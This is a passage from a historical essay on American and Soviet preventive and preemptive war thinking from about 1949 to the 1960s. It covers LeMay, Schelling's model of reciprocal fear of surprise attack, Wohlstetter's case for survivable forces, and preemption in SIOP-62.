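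The distinction between preventive war and preemption is also hard to maintain for anyone who thinks war is certain. A general who believes the Soviet Union will attack within five years can see striking first as preemption on a longer timescale. The Joint Chiefs came close to this position in November 1954, when Radford predicted a showdown by 1959 or 1960.

Other disagreements are about evidence. Marc Trachtenberg, a historian who teaches political science at UCLA, finds that preventive thinking was widespread and influential until about 1954. The strategist Bernard Brodie remembered it as a live issue only for "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans before 1950. In *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012), which discusses a collection of Trachtenberg's essays, Richard Betts praises him for admitting that his research had proved his earlier view of how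 common the preventive motive was wrong.

Betts also complains that Trachtenberg pays too little attention to the difference between preventive and preemptive war. If he is right, a stricter definition would move some of Trachtenberg's examples from one category to the other. Robert Jervis thinks Trachtenberg assembles scattered actions into a coherent strategy, when leaders often improvise and follow contradictory policies. Eisenhower's shifting remarks about preventive war in 1953 and 1954 are a good example, since he may not have had a settled view.

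Rosenberg (1983), in *The Origins of Overkill*, emphasizes preemption, which he sees as built into SAC's operational plans. His argument is compatible with Trachtenberg's, because officers could debate preventive war while their staffs prepared a strike on warning. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group gives Rosenberg some support, since it found in 1955 that the planned offensive could not stop a Soviet strike unless the United States hit first. But the offensive might still have started too late to do so, and the planners may have known this.

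Trevor Albertson makes the most specific claim, which is about LeMay alone. In *Winning Armageddon* (2019), which draws largely on LeMay's papers, he argues that LeMay wanted to strike first only once it was clear that the enemy was preparing a surprise attack. Kenneth Katz, reviewing the book for Air University Press, writes that LeMay clearly distinguished preemption from preventive war and thought preemption should target the enemy's air force, not its cities.

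Katz finds the argument well supported but says Albertson leaves two questions open. Spy flights over the Soviet Union were rare, so it is unclear why LeMay trusted his intelligence enough to act on it. The book also doesn't establish whether preemption was official policy or only LeMay's recommendation. The historian John Curatola partly answers the second question in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Winning Armageddon*, where he writes that LeMay failed to persuade the country's leaders to change their stated policy.

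Historians also differ in how they judge these officers. Edward Kaplan considers Air Force leaders more reasonable than their reputation suggests. *Embracing the Bomb* (Cillessen 1997), a study of their ethics, describes men devoted to the Constitution who assumed that another country would be the aggressor and that elected civilians would give the order. Redman accuses several of the same generals of insubordination because they drafted preventive war plans and pressed them on civilian officials against the president's policy. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a general can lobby hard against a policy and still refuse to attack without orders.

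### Words, plans, policy and orders

Much of the confusion clears up if we separate four questions: what officers argued for, what the plans assumed, what national policy allowed, and what a president would have done. Trachtenberg and Redman write mostly about the first, and Rosenberg writes about the second. None of them settles the last two.

| | Around 1950 | Around 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| What officers said | Kenney and Anderson wanted to attack soon; LeMay wanted to be able to strike before Soviet bombers left | Open calls for preventive war had faded; LeMay still wanted to strike first |
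| What plans assumed | First atomic strike on the sixth day, mainly against cities | Soviet atomic forces had top priority, with cities attacked at about the same time |
| What policy allowed | No preventive war; LeMay thought existing policies implied absorbing the first blow | Written rejection of preventive war; no clear rule on striking after a warning |
| What the president would have ordered | Truman opposed preventive war; his response to a warning is unknown | Eisenhower rejected preventive war and in 1956 thought a surprise attack on warning nearly impossible |

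The plans changed most between 1949 and 1957. Officers' statements changed less, since LeMay wanted to strike first in both years. Policy became clearer about preventive war but not about preemption.

The last row is the most important and the least certain. No president in these years received convincing warning of a Soviet attack, so nobody knows how either man would have reacted. Eisenhower's diary is the best evidence, but he wrote it in peacetime, about a hypothetical warning that lasted a month. He might have decided differently if he had reports of loaded bombers and only a day to act.

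### Was "preemption" a polite name for preventive war?

Officers had good reason to avoid the phrase "preventive war", especially after Anderson lost his command for advocating it in public. Some had been using other words for years. The Bikini board used "retaliation" for an attack on a country that had not yet fired, and Kenney denied that his proposal was preventive war. It would not be surprising if others had used "preemption" as another name for preventive war.

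One way to tell preventive war from preemption is to look for a deadline. Kenney's proposal and Project Control both had one. An officer who sincerely favoured preemption would not have set one, because he would have been content never to strike if the Soviet Union never prepared to attack.

The distinction between preemption and preventive war also depends on what an officer counted as preparation for an attack. Loading bombs is a reasonable sign that an attack is imminent. Anderson, and sometimes the Bikini board, treated building bombs as enough, but a strike on that basis is preventive war, even if it is called "preemption."

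Curatola finds that LeMay argued for preemption in both public and classified settings, which suggests that he wasn't using the term to hide support for preventive war. By Redman's account, other generals promoted preventive war within the Air Force long after 1950, so LeMay could probably have done the same among colleagues if he had wanted to.

On this evidence LeMay probably meant what he said, although a book based largely on his own papers may show him as he wished to appear. The bigger problem is that he never seems to have decided what signs of an attack would be enough for him to strike first. The weaker the signs he accepted, the more likely he was to attack a country that was not about to attack. In Sprague's story, he was willing to act on an ambiguous sign.

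A SAC document listing the signs that would have led LeMay to ask for permission to launch would help settle the matter. So would a record of what he recommended during a real alarm, when he had to decide whether the evidence was good enough.

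## How fear of being struck first can cause a war

A government that would strike only on warning of an attack can still start a war nobody wants if its rival follows the same rule. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for RAND, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational governments could frighten each other into such a war. Schelling (1980) opens the version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar just leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

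Crisis instability is the same predicament between states, and it can arise even if neither wants anything that a war could win.

### When striking costs less than waiting

Suppose two countries are in a crisis. Each would lose 20 million people if it struck first, 40 million if both struck at once, 60 million if the other struck first, and nobody if neither struck. (These figures are invented, like all the deaths and probabilities in the examples below.) Let q be the chance that the other side will attack.

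A government that waits can expect to lose 60q million people. A government that strikes loses 40 million if the other side was attacking too, and 20 million if it was not. Striking is therefore the cheaper choice when

60q > 20(1 − q) + 40q, which is the same as q > 1/2.

| Chance that the other side attacks | Expected deaths from waiting (millions) | Expected deaths from striking (millions) |
|---|---|---|
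| 20 percent | 12 | 24 |
| 50 percent | 30 | 30 |
| 80 percent | 48 | 36 |

For other figures, let F be the cost of striking first, B the cost if both strike, and S the cost of being struck first. Striking pays when

q > F ÷ (F + S − B).

F is the loss from attacking a country that was not going to attack. S − B is the extra loss a government suffers if it waits and the other country attacks. Schelling's general condition compares the same two mistakes.

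Now suppose that all three kinds of war would kill 50 million people. Striking would kill 50 million for certain, while waiting would kill an expected 50q million, so waiting is better unless the government is completely sure that the attack is coming. Even fear of a terrible war gives a government no reason to strike first if going first would not reduce the deaths.

The calculation includes only a government's own dead. In the first example, every war kills 80 million people in all, either 20 million on one side and 60 million on the other, or 40 million on each. A government that cared equally about both populations would never strike, because striking first only moves deaths from one country to the other.

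### Do the fears multiply?

In Schelling's simplest model, two players who calculate correctly do not drive each other to attack through small fears of being attacked. He wanted to know whether the common assumption that such fears feed on each other holds for players like these. On that assumption, if I think there is a small chance that you will attack, I become a little more likely to attack, which frightens you, and so on until one of us does.

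He gave each side a fixed probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, an accident or a mistaken view of its interests, and assumed that both sides know both probabilities. His first example has the same structure as the one above, but he measured the outcomes on a different scale.

If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking by mistake, each expects to lose less by waiting than by striking first. Each also sees that the other will reach the same conclusion, so neither has any further reason to fear an attack, and the chance of a mistaken one stays at 20 percent on each side. If both chances are 80 percent, both sides strike at once.

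The uneven case is more worrying, because one unreliable government is enough to make war certain. Suppose that one government has an 80 percent chance of attacking by mistake and its rival only 20 percent. The reliable government has the original reason to strike, because it expects to lose 36 million people if it does and 48 million if it waits. The unreliable government would have waited if it had faced only a 20 percent risk, but it now expects a certain attack, so it strikes too.

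In this model, mutual fear either adds nothing to the danger or makes war inevitable. Schelling got the same result when he let the players take turns over many rounds.

The model's result is reassuring largely because it assumes each side knows exactly how likely the other is to attack by mistake. Schelling made that assumption deliberately, to find out whether worry about the other side's worry could cause a war by itself. In the 1950s neither government had anything like this knowledge. Soviet leaders had to guess how much influence generals like LeMay had and what the Americans believed about Soviet intentions.

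Fears do multiply in Schelling's other models, where a player responds to danger by becoming somewhat more likely to attack. Nervous people with guns behave this way. A council that decides by vote might too, if its members would accept different levels of risk and some miss the meeting. As the danger rises, a majority of those present becomes more likely to favor war.

His most important case is a warning system that makes mistakes. It can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or the reverse. For a given amount of money, a commander can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. When an attack seems more likely, he sensibly acts on less evidence, which makes him more likely to launch on a false alarm. This puts his opponent in more danger, so the opponent also acts on less evidence. Both sides become more likely to start a war, even though neither has panicked.

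Whether this process settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side has a 10 percent chance of attacking whatever happens, plus half of the chance it sees that the other will attack. Each side's chance of attacking then climbs from 10 to 15 to 17.5 percent and levels off at 20. If each side adds four-fifths instead of half, the chance levels off at 50 percent, where striking would be a reasonable choice anyway. If each adds nine-tenths, it rises to certainty.

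Schelling showed that both sides would be safer if they agreed to make their warning systems less sensitive, but he saw no easy way to enforce the agreement. Inspectors can count radars, but they can't measure how much evidence a commander will require before acting on a warning, because that depends on his instructions and his composure at the time. There might be no proof that one side had cheated until war began.

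These results are about imaginary players, so they are not evidence of how often real governments behave this way. They do show that a spiral of fear needs something specific to drive it, such as a hair-trigger response to warning.

### Why preparing to preempt looks like preparing to attack

SAC would have loaded its bombs and moved its bombers and tankers forward in the same way for a preemptive attack as for a preventive war. A plan was preemptive if the Americans intended to strike only if the Soviet Union was about to attack, and Soviet intelligence could not have learned that intention from photographs of the preparations.

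Suppose each side begins a crisis believing there is a 20 percent chance that the other will attack. The United States loads some bombers as a precaution. Soviet leaders notice, raise their estimate to 35 percent and move their bombers north so that a strike on their home airfields would not destroy them all. American analysts see the move and raise their estimate to 55 percent, which is enough to justify striking in the first example above. The analysts may be right to raise it, because the Soviet Union really has become more likely to attack.

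Preparations made years earlier can also raise the danger by changing what each side would lose. Suppose that SAC improves its attack on airfields, so that the United States would lose 10 million people instead of 20 million if it struck first, and the Soviet Union would lose 70 million instead of 60 million if it were struck first. The American threshold falls from one-half to one-third, and the Soviet threshold falls from one-half to two-fifths even though Soviet forces have not changed.

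A country may therefore be safer if its rival knows that it cannot be taken by surprise. If Soviet crews could always take off before American bombs arrived, then once an American attack was coming, the Soviet Union would lose 40 million people whether it waited or struck first, so it would gain nothing by striking first. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime atomic bomb project, made a similar point about intentions in a speech reported in December 1957 and quoted by Schelling. Groves thought America's reluctance to strike first put it at a military disadvantage but also made a Soviet attack less likely.

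### Soviet marshals and the problem of surprise

For years Soviet doctrine largely dismissed the idea that a first strike could decide a war. Stalin said in 1942 that the outcome of a war depended on "permanently operating factors": the strength of the home front, the army's morale, the number and quality of its divisions, its weapons and the ability of its commanders. The doctrine suited a country that had just survived a surprise attack. By the early 1950s Soviet writers had turned it into a general rule that surprise could bring only temporary success.

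The rule began to weaken after Stalin's death in 1953. That November General Nikolai Talenskiy suggested in the General Staff's journal, *Military Thought*, that surprise could decide a war, according to the CIA's *Strategic Surprise* (1959). More senior officers then made public statements. In February 1955 Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, the chief of staff, wrote that being ready to "answer blow with blow is not enough" and that a threatened country also had to deprive the aggressor of surprise, according to the CIA's *Politics and Doctrinal Differences Among the Soviet Military Elite* (1955).

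Pavel Rotmistrov, a marshal of tank troops, published the first long public Soviet discussion of surprise attack in the army newspaper *Red Star* on 24 March 1955. He argued that a surprise attack could decide a war under some conditions, but could not bring victory over "a serious and strong enemy". He described surprise as a weapon of aggressors, but he also quoted Lenin on the need to master every means of fighting that an enemy might have, which left open the possibility that the Soviet Union would use surprise too. The month before, in *Military Thought*, he had gone further and written that Soviet forces should be ready to strike preemptively if an enemy tried to attack by surprise.

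Herbert Dinerstein, a RAND specialist on the Soviet Union, concluded from writing of this kind that the country had officially adopted a strategy of preemptive war in 1955. He published this view in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1958, and General V. Kurasov denied it in *Red Star* that April. Dinerstein (1958) translated the reply, with his comments, in *On the Question of the Pre-emptive Blow*. He noted that *Military Thought* had once used the words "preventive" and "preemptive" together to distinguish them, while Kurasov used them as if they meant the same thing and rejected both. Dinerstein took this as a sign that Kurasov knew the difference and was blurring it for propaganda. He also thought that an earlier Soviet denial of any plan for preventive war might well have been sincere.

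Kurasov's article is poor evidence of Soviet plans, but it illustrates well how American precautions could look from Moscow. He complained that American commanders had more than once sent bombers loaded with hydrogen bombs towards the Soviet Union. Bombers that took off on a warning under SAC's positive control would have looked much like this to a Soviet radar operator. Kurasov also quoted the columnist Drew Pearson, who had described the report of Sprague's panel as an argument for preventive war, though the panel's main concern had been that SAC could not survive a surprise attack.

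Dinerstein probably dated the official policy too early. The CIA's 1959 study found that most Soviet military writers still held the position of 1955, that surprise could not defeat a strong and well-prepared opponent. But in August 1958 Colonel I. Korotkov warned that being late with "counteractions" could mean defeat in the whole war, and he seemed to mean action against an enemy that was about to attack, not one that already had. In December Colonel P. Sidorov proposed adding surprise to Stalin's list of permanent factors, but nobody in the Soviet press took up his suggestion or rebutted it.

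The CIA later obtained top-secret Soviet military papers. Its analyst Irwin Halpern used them in *Soviet Strategic Doctrine for the Start of War* (1962), which dated the Soviet adoption of preemption to 1961. He found that Soviet officers hinted at preemption in 1960 and that it was nearly acknowledged by July 1961. A public version followed in October, when the defence minister told a party congress that the armed forces must forestall a surprise attack with a "timely and devastating blow". Halpern's material began in January 1960, so he could not rule out an earlier secret decision. But if preemption had been settled policy since 1955, senior officers would hardly have needed to hint at it in secret papers five years later.

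Halpern's explanation for the change closely resembles Schelling's theory. He found no sign that the Soviet Union meant to start a war unless it thought a Western attack was imminent. But its commanders saw American nuclear forces growing quickly and doubted that they could retaliate effectively after an American first strike. They seem to have concluded that the country could survive the opening phase of a war only by striking first. Halpern thought the American build-up had made a deliberate Soviet attack less likely and a preemptive one more likely. He also expected Soviet leaders to act on uncertain evidence, since they would probably never have proof that the United States had irrevocably decided to attack.

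In March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, warned that another world war would destroy world civilisation. If he was right, preemption was pointless, because all three kinds of war would be about equally disastrous and going first would save nobody. Six weeks later he returned to the orthodox claim that only capitalism would perish. The CIA's analysts suspected that the Soviet armed forces had worried about the effect of his warning on morale and on their budget.

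### Why preemptive wars have been rare

Fear of being struck first seems to have caused few wars. In a 1995 article, "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth", the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three examples among all the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. RAND accepts only the 1967 attack as clearly preemptive.

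*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, a paper posted on a University of Notre Dame website, gives a much higher figure, but it counts both kinds of war together. Its best estimate is that 29 percent of 79 major wars since the Napoleonic Wars, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive. Unless Reiter missed many preemptive wars, nearly all of these must have been preventive. States seem to have gone to war far more often because they feared a rival would grow stronger over the years than because they feared an imminent attack.

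The cost of war is one likely reason. A teaching page, Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, explains that an advantage in striking first leads to war only if it outweighs the costs of fighting. Suppose two countries dispute a province, and each has a 60 percent chance of winning it by striking first. If war would cost each of them 15 percent of the province's value, each should accept any deal worth at least 45 percent, so they can divide the province peacefully. If war would cost each only 5 percent, each will hold out for at least 55 percent, and no division can satisfy both. Nuclear war would cost far more than almost any province is worth, so nuclear rivals should have many possible deals that both prefer to war.

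That argument works best while the two sides are still bargaining. A government that believes the other side's bombers will leave tonight has no obvious offer to make, because it thinks the other side has already chosen war.

Striking first can also lose a country the support of its allies. On 6 October 1973 Israel's leaders learned that Egypt and Syria would attack later that day. The chief of staff wanted to hit Syria from the air first, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, largely because she feared losing American support, although Israel had preempted six years earlier. The United States had a similar reason for restraint in the 1950s, because it might have lost the alliance it was fighting to defend if it had struck an enemy that had not yet fired. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, however, regards Americans' moral aversion to starting wars as probably the main reason the country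 did not exploit its nuclear monopoly.

Leaders also distrust warnings. Stalin received many in the spring of 1941 and dismissed them, partly because he thought other countries were trying to draw him into a war with Germany. A leader who has seen several false alarms will be slow to start a nuclear war over another warning. That makes preemption less likely but a surprise attack more likely to succeed. Commanders who have suffered such an attack may demand a quicker response next time. In February 1955 a Soviet general, V. Vorobyov, wrote that his people had learned a hard lesson in the last war and would not let an enemy surprise them again.

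These restraints are real, but the historical record is a weaker guide to nuclear rivals than it seems. Before 1945, a first strike could rarely destroy an opponent's main forces within hours. The country attacked might lose territory or ships, but it could usually keep fighting. Nuclear weapons potentially made striking first a much greater advantage. They also made war far more destructive, which gives leaders more reason to avoid it. Wars fought without nuclear weapons cannot show which effect is stronger.

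A rare event can still be important if it is bad enough. If there were a 1 percent chance each year of a preemptive war that would kill 60 million people, the expected toll would be 600,000 lives a year.

### How unstable the 1950s were

Many people at the time thought the danger was slight. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, in which Albert Wohlstetter argued the opposite, names Winston Churchill among those who thought nuclear weapons on both sides were enough to prevent a major war. George Kennan, the diplomat who had first proposed containing the Soviet Union, called American concern about surprise attack obsessive. They were in effect assuming that the side that struck first would suffer about as much as the side that struck second.

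This was close to the truth for the Soviet Union in the mid-1950s. Even if a Soviet first strike in 1955 had destroyed nine-tenths of the American stockpile, the remaining weapons would probably have outnumbered the whole Soviet arsenal. Striking first would therefore have made sense for Soviet leaders only if they were almost certain of an American attack.

The United States had much less to lose, so it was more tempted to strike first. If a first strike worked as well as SAC hoped, it might have cut American deaths to a small fraction of what the country would have suffered by waiting. But if the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group was right that a few surviving aircraft could carry most of the Soviet bombs, a first strike might have saved rather few people.

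| Point of view (invented figures, millions of its own dead) | Strikes first | Both strike | Is struck first | Striking pays if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, if the first strike destroys most Soviet bombs | 4 | 8 | 14 | 40 percent |
| United States, if most Soviet bombs arrive anyway | 12 | 13 | 14 | 92 percent |
| Soviet Union, if much of SAC survives any first strike | 50 | 55 | 60 | 91 percent |

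In a crisis, the president's threshold for striking first would have depended on which forecast he believed. LeMay was confident in blunting, which supported the forecast in the first row, while the evaluation group's calculations supported the one in the second. Overestimating what a first strike could do was therefore dangerous in itself, because weaker evidence of a coming Soviet attack would then seem good enough to act on.

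A threshold of 40 percent is high, but someone reasoning badly could have reached it. In the earlier example of a Berlin crisis, the mistaken estimate of 49 percent would have justified a strike for someone optimistic about how much it would blunt the enemy's attack. Correcting the estimate to 9 percent would have left nobody with a justification for striking.

The high Soviet threshold gave only partial protection. Soviet leaders could have decided to strike without expecting victory if they were convinced that American bombers were coming anyway. If the Americans seemed likely to preempt, the Soviet estimate of q could have risen very quickly. This is the uneven case in Schelling's model, where one side's readiness to attack gives the other a reason to attack.

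A war of this kind was probably unlikely in any given year before 1957. The Soviet Union had little to gain by striking first, Eisenhower was reluctant to do so, and neither government is known to have received a convincing warning that the other was about to launch. But the absence of such a war between 1949 and 1957 is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Even with a 1 percent chance of war each year, eight years of peace would have been about 92 percent likely.

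Each increase in Soviet strength made preventive war less attractive to the United States. But as long as SAC's bombers could be destroyed on the ground, greater Soviet strength also gave American commanders a stronger reason to strike first in a crisis.

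## Forces that could survive an attack, and the first-strike option that remained

SAC had less reason to strike first once its weapons could survive an attack. From the mid-1950s the United States kept more bombers ready for take-off, began building radar that could detect missiles, and later put its own missiles in submarines and underground silos. Some of these measures gave the president more time to decide, and others removed the need to decide quickly. But none reduced the number of Soviet weapons, and preemption stayed in American war plans.

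### The Killian panel's timetable

James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a study of surprise attack for Eisenhower. According to MIT, his 42 engineers and scientists held 307 meetings with defence and intelligence organisations before delivering their report on 14 February 1955.

The panel included a timetable of how the military balance would change. *Notes by Killian for Presentation to the President* later described a transition from "very great offensive advantage" to a less favourable position. In August 1955 Robert Sprague told the National Security Council that the period of greatest advantage might end closer to the end of 1958 than to 1960, because Soviet means of delivery had improved (State Department, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1955).

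Kenney and the Project Control team had treated a similar deadline as a reason to attack or coerce the Soviet Union. Harold Stassen, who was working on disarmament for Eisenhower, saw the timetable as a reason to negotiate early. He thought Soviet leaders would probably be more amenable while they knew they were weaker. He said this did not mean using the advantage "for military purposes". Eisenhower compared it to negotiating from strength.

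The panel wanted the government to give the intercontinental ballistic missile the highest national priority and to develop a shorter-range missile at the same time, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *February 13, 1955*. The panel also made recommendations on SAC's security. The council asked for a briefing on SAC's vulnerability, and Eisenhower wanted to know where it was exposed and how badly. He was less enthusiastic about missiles. He wanted a few as a deterrent, but said that if each side could fire 1,000 a day at the other, he would want to leave for Argentina.

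At the same meeting Eisenhower agreed that the United States should "knock out their SAC first", which shows that he supported blunting while he was asking how to protect SAC. He was discussing which targets to attack first in a war, so the remark does not show that he meant to start one.

### Wohlstetter on what would be left

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which RAND published in 1958, Albert Wohlstetter argued that a force deters an attack only if enough of it would survive to retaliate. He thought most people made the mistake of counting all the weapons a country had, rather than those that would survive an attack. Building more bombers than the enemy would be little help if a surprise attack could destroy them all on the ground.

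The journalist Richard Rovere had written that attacking the United States would be folly even if the Soviet Union had 10,000 missiles and the Americans had only ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that even if each bomber had its own extremely strong shelter, its chance of surviving would be about one in a million. The Soviet Union could fire 1,000 missiles at each shelter, and even if each missile had only a 1.4 percent chance of destroying its target, the chance that all 1,000 would fail is about one in a million.

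Surviving the attack was only one of six obstacles a retaliatory force had to overcome. It also had to be affordable and safe in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, carry enough fuel to reach the enemy, get past the enemy's defences and destroy targets that might have shelters. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000, and that it would take about 60 if the inhabitants had strong blast shelters.

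He compared two countries that could each disarm the other to gunmen in a Western duel, where letting the other man shoot first would be extremely risky. If both countries could retaliate after any attack, they could take the time to check an alarm before acting.

Wohlstetter was probably too ready to believe that Soviet leaders would gamble. He thought they might become confident of losing far fewer than the 20 million people they had lost in the Second World War, and might prefer those losses to a disastrous defeat elsewhere. To be that confident, they would have had to expect a huge, unrehearsed attack to work almost perfectly. But his main argument holds even if Soviet leaders were cautious, because a vulnerable force gives its own commanders a reason to use it early.

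### What each measure did

| Measure | When | Effect on the president's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Moving bombers back from overseas bases | From the early 1950s | Bought time, because attackers had farther to fly |
| Ground alert | Expanded between 1954 and 1960 | Made better use of a short warning |
| Dispersal | Under way by the late 1950s | Bought a little time by forcing the attacker to send a larger, more visible raid |
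| Positive control | In use by 1958 | Bought time after take-off |
| Missile-warning radar | Under development by 1960 | Bought minutes |
| Missile submarines | From 1960 | Largely removed the need to decide quickly |
| Protected silos | From the early 1960s | Largely removed the need to decide quickly, as long as enemy missiles were inaccurate |

The Air Force moved bombers home because the Soviet Union could deliver perhaps 50 to 100 times as much explosive power on bases near its territory as on the United States. Wainstein and colleagues record that SAC put a growing share of its bombers at home on 15-minute alert. Alert worked well against bombers that radar could detect hours away, less well against intercontinental missiles, and poorly against missiles fired from submarines near the coast.

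Dispersal gave the attacker more targets, but the attacker could usually add missiles more cheaply than the defender could add bases. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers and its tankers cost about $500 million over five years, and that an enemy missile that could destroy it cost about $16 million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker would destroy about ten dollars' worth of aircraft for every dollar spent.

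Positive control let SAC launch its bombers to save them from an attack before the president had decided whether to go to war. The alternative was to send them towards their targets with orders to continue unless recalled. Suppose SAC launched 300 bombers on a false alarm, and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of missing the recall. (These figures are invented.) There would be a 26 percent chance that at least one would go on to attack the Soviet Union, and after ten such alarms the chance would be 95 percent. Under positive control, bombers turned back unless they received an order to attack, so the same radio fault would keep only about one bomber in 1,000 from attacking in a real war.

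Nobody could reliably recall a missile, so a president needed much better evidence of an attack before launching missiles than before sending bombers. Radar gave little time to gather that evidence, because missiles covered in minutes a distance that took bombers hours. Silos and submarines were a better solution, because if enough missiles could survive an attack, the president could wait to retaliate until the first explosions proved the attack was real.

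But submarines could retaliate only if the order reached them. Wohlstetter warned that an enemy might jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centres. He and Henry Rowen later argued in RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* that the system of control had to survive the same attack the weapons were supposed to deter. A president who feared losing contact with his forces would still have had a reason to act quickly.

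Some new missiles increased the danger. The United States planned to put its Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, close to the Soviet Union and, according to press reports, without blast-resistant shelters. Their liquid-oxygen supply also made them slow to prepare. They would probably have been of little use after a Soviet attack, but they could have hit Soviet bases quickly in an American first strike. Wohlstetter thought such weapons could look like preparations for a first strike and so provoke a war.

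### Was a third of SAC in the air?

Sprague recalled in an interview with WGBH that a third of SAC's planes were in the air around the clock within a week of his November 1957 warning to Eisenhower. Flying records also contradict this. According to figures given to a Senate committee in 1956, which Wohlstetter cites, SAC's bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month, or about 4 percent of the time, and that included aircraft that had no bombs and were not fully fuelled. The Air Force hoped to reach 45 hours, about 6 percent, within a couple of years. To keep a third of the force in the air, each bomber would have had to average 244 hours a month.

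Sprague's own account also makes the claim unlikely. He said it took nine months before more than 168 bombers could get off the ground on tactical warning alone. A third of SAC would have been several hundred aircraft, so if he had been right about the air patrols, SAC would have passed 168 within the first week.

Many others shared this mistaken belief. At a Princeton conference on NATO in June 1957, five months before Sprague saw Eisenhower, most participants thought it reasonable to suppose that a third of SAC was always in the air. Sprague may have confused air patrols with SAC's goal for ground alert.

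### Did readiness make accidents more likely?

Wohlstetter acknowledged that alertness, dispersal and mobility increased the risk of an unintended war, because more people handled weapons that were ready to use and governments had less time to interpret a warning. He cited two B-47 accidents in 1958, at Sidi Slimane in Morocco and at Florence in South Carolina, but did not think either was likely to have caused a misunderstanding with Moscow. He also worried about individuals acting on their own and about governments misreading each other's intentions.

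Wohlstetter thought these measures prevented more danger than they created. Whether he was right depends on how likely a deliberate attack was without them. Suppose, using invented figures, that alert forces reduce the annual chance of a deliberate attack from 1 percent to 0.2 percent but add a 0.1 percent chance of accidental war. The total risk falls from 1 percent to 0.3 percent. But if alert forces reduce the chance of a deliberate attack from only 0.05 percent to 0.01 percent, and add the same risk of accidental war, the total rises from 0.05 percent to 0.11 percent. Someone like Kennan, who thought that fear of surprise attack was obsessive, could therefore reasonably have opposed the alert that Wohlstetter supported.

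The case against readiness is much weaker for missiles in silos and submarines than for bombers, because missiles that can survive an attack do not have to be launched on a false alarm, while bombers on alert have to take off whenever a warning seems serious.

Readiness also made strategic warning harder to obtain. An intelligence agency had some chance of seeing bombers move when they needed days of preparation, but a force that was always ready could attack with few visible preparations. A president would therefore have had less evidence on which to order a preemptive attack, although quicker American forces could have carried it out sooner.

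### Preemption in the first integrated war plan

Air Force planners continued to distinguish preemption from preventive war, which national policy rejected. In December 1958 Colonel Brian Gunderson spoke to the staff of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, which estimated the damage from nuclear war for the National Security Council. He said that rejecting preventive war did not mean the United States had to suffer a surprise attack before launching its bombers, and that the Air Force could take the "initiative". William Burr, who edited the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs of Nuclear War* (2014), thinks Gunderson probably meant preemption, since he also mentioned strategic warning.

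The subcommittee's staff had meanwhile begun a study for Eisenhower that led to the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, SIOP-62, which combined the armed services' separate nuclear plans. Eisenhower approved it in late 1960. The staff had compared attacks on military targets, attacks on cities and industry, and a mixture of the two. They preferred the mixture, which they expected to destroy or neutralise most of the enemy's nuclear forces and to cause casualties among more than 35 percent of the Soviet population and 15 percent of China's.

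Under the preemptive option, the president could order an attack after receiving strategic warning of a Soviet one. The aim would have been to destroy Soviet weapons before they could be launched. But the plan was based on the mixed target list, so a strike intended to protect American cities could also have killed tens of millions of Soviet and Chinese civilians, even if China was not about to attack.

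Kennedy received a briefing on the plan on 13 September 1961. According to Wyrick (2016), in *The Evolution of Air and Nuclear Doctrine*, he rejected it as unusable because it was so inflexible. This is different from objecting to preemption.

### Kennedy and the nuclear stalemate

The subcommittee still saw some advantage for the United States in 1962, when it studied a hypothetical 1965 war that began in Vietnam and Laos. In one version the Soviet Union preempted, and in the other the United States did. Both countries suffered millions of deaths, but the subcommittee judged that the balance of strength would favour the United States in both versions.

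A year later it reached a bleaker conclusion after examining several possible wars between 1964 and 1968, with one side or the other striking first. It found that neither country could escape "very severe damage and high casualties" in a full nuclear exchange, even if the United States launched first.

General Leon Johnson, the subcommittee's director, briefed Kennedy and his advisers on 12 September 1963. Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a nuclear stalemate and said, "Preemption was not possible for us", as Burr records. The United States could still have fired first, but Kennedy meant that doing so would no longer save the country from disaster. Johnson thought nuclear war was now impossible if rational men controlled governments. Secretary of State Dean Rusk was less confident, fearing that one side might push the other too far if both believed nobody would use nuclear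 weapons.

The preemptive option nevertheless stayed in the war plan. On 15 November 1963, two months after the briefing, the subcommittee's staff completed a study of how to end a nuclear war. One of its cases was an American preemptive attack based on certain knowledge that the Soviet Union was preparing to strike. Assuming certainty left out the hardest part of the president's decision, because real intelligence was unlikely to be that good.

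Planners had an understandable reason to keep the option of striking first. If a president were somehow sure that an attack was coming, striking first could save millions of American lives even if it reduced the death toll only modestly. But the smaller the reduction, the more certain he would have had to be for striking first to be the better choice.

American silos had made it safer for the United States to wait, but Soviet silos did more to remove the advantage of striking first. A top-secret American study from the late 1960s, in the National Security Archive's *Changing US-Soviet Strategic Relationships*, estimated that Soviet retaliation after an American first strike could kill 80 to 100 million Americans, up from 25 to 35 million in early 1965, mainly because the Soviet Union had dispersed and protected its missiles.

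By the 1970s American satellites could give about 25 minutes' warning of a missile attack, enough time to launch American missiles before the Soviet ones landed. Such a launch would have been a response to tactical warning, not preemption, but a false alarm could still have started a war. The president also had very little time to decide, even though many American missiles were in silos and submarines designed to survive an attack if he waited.

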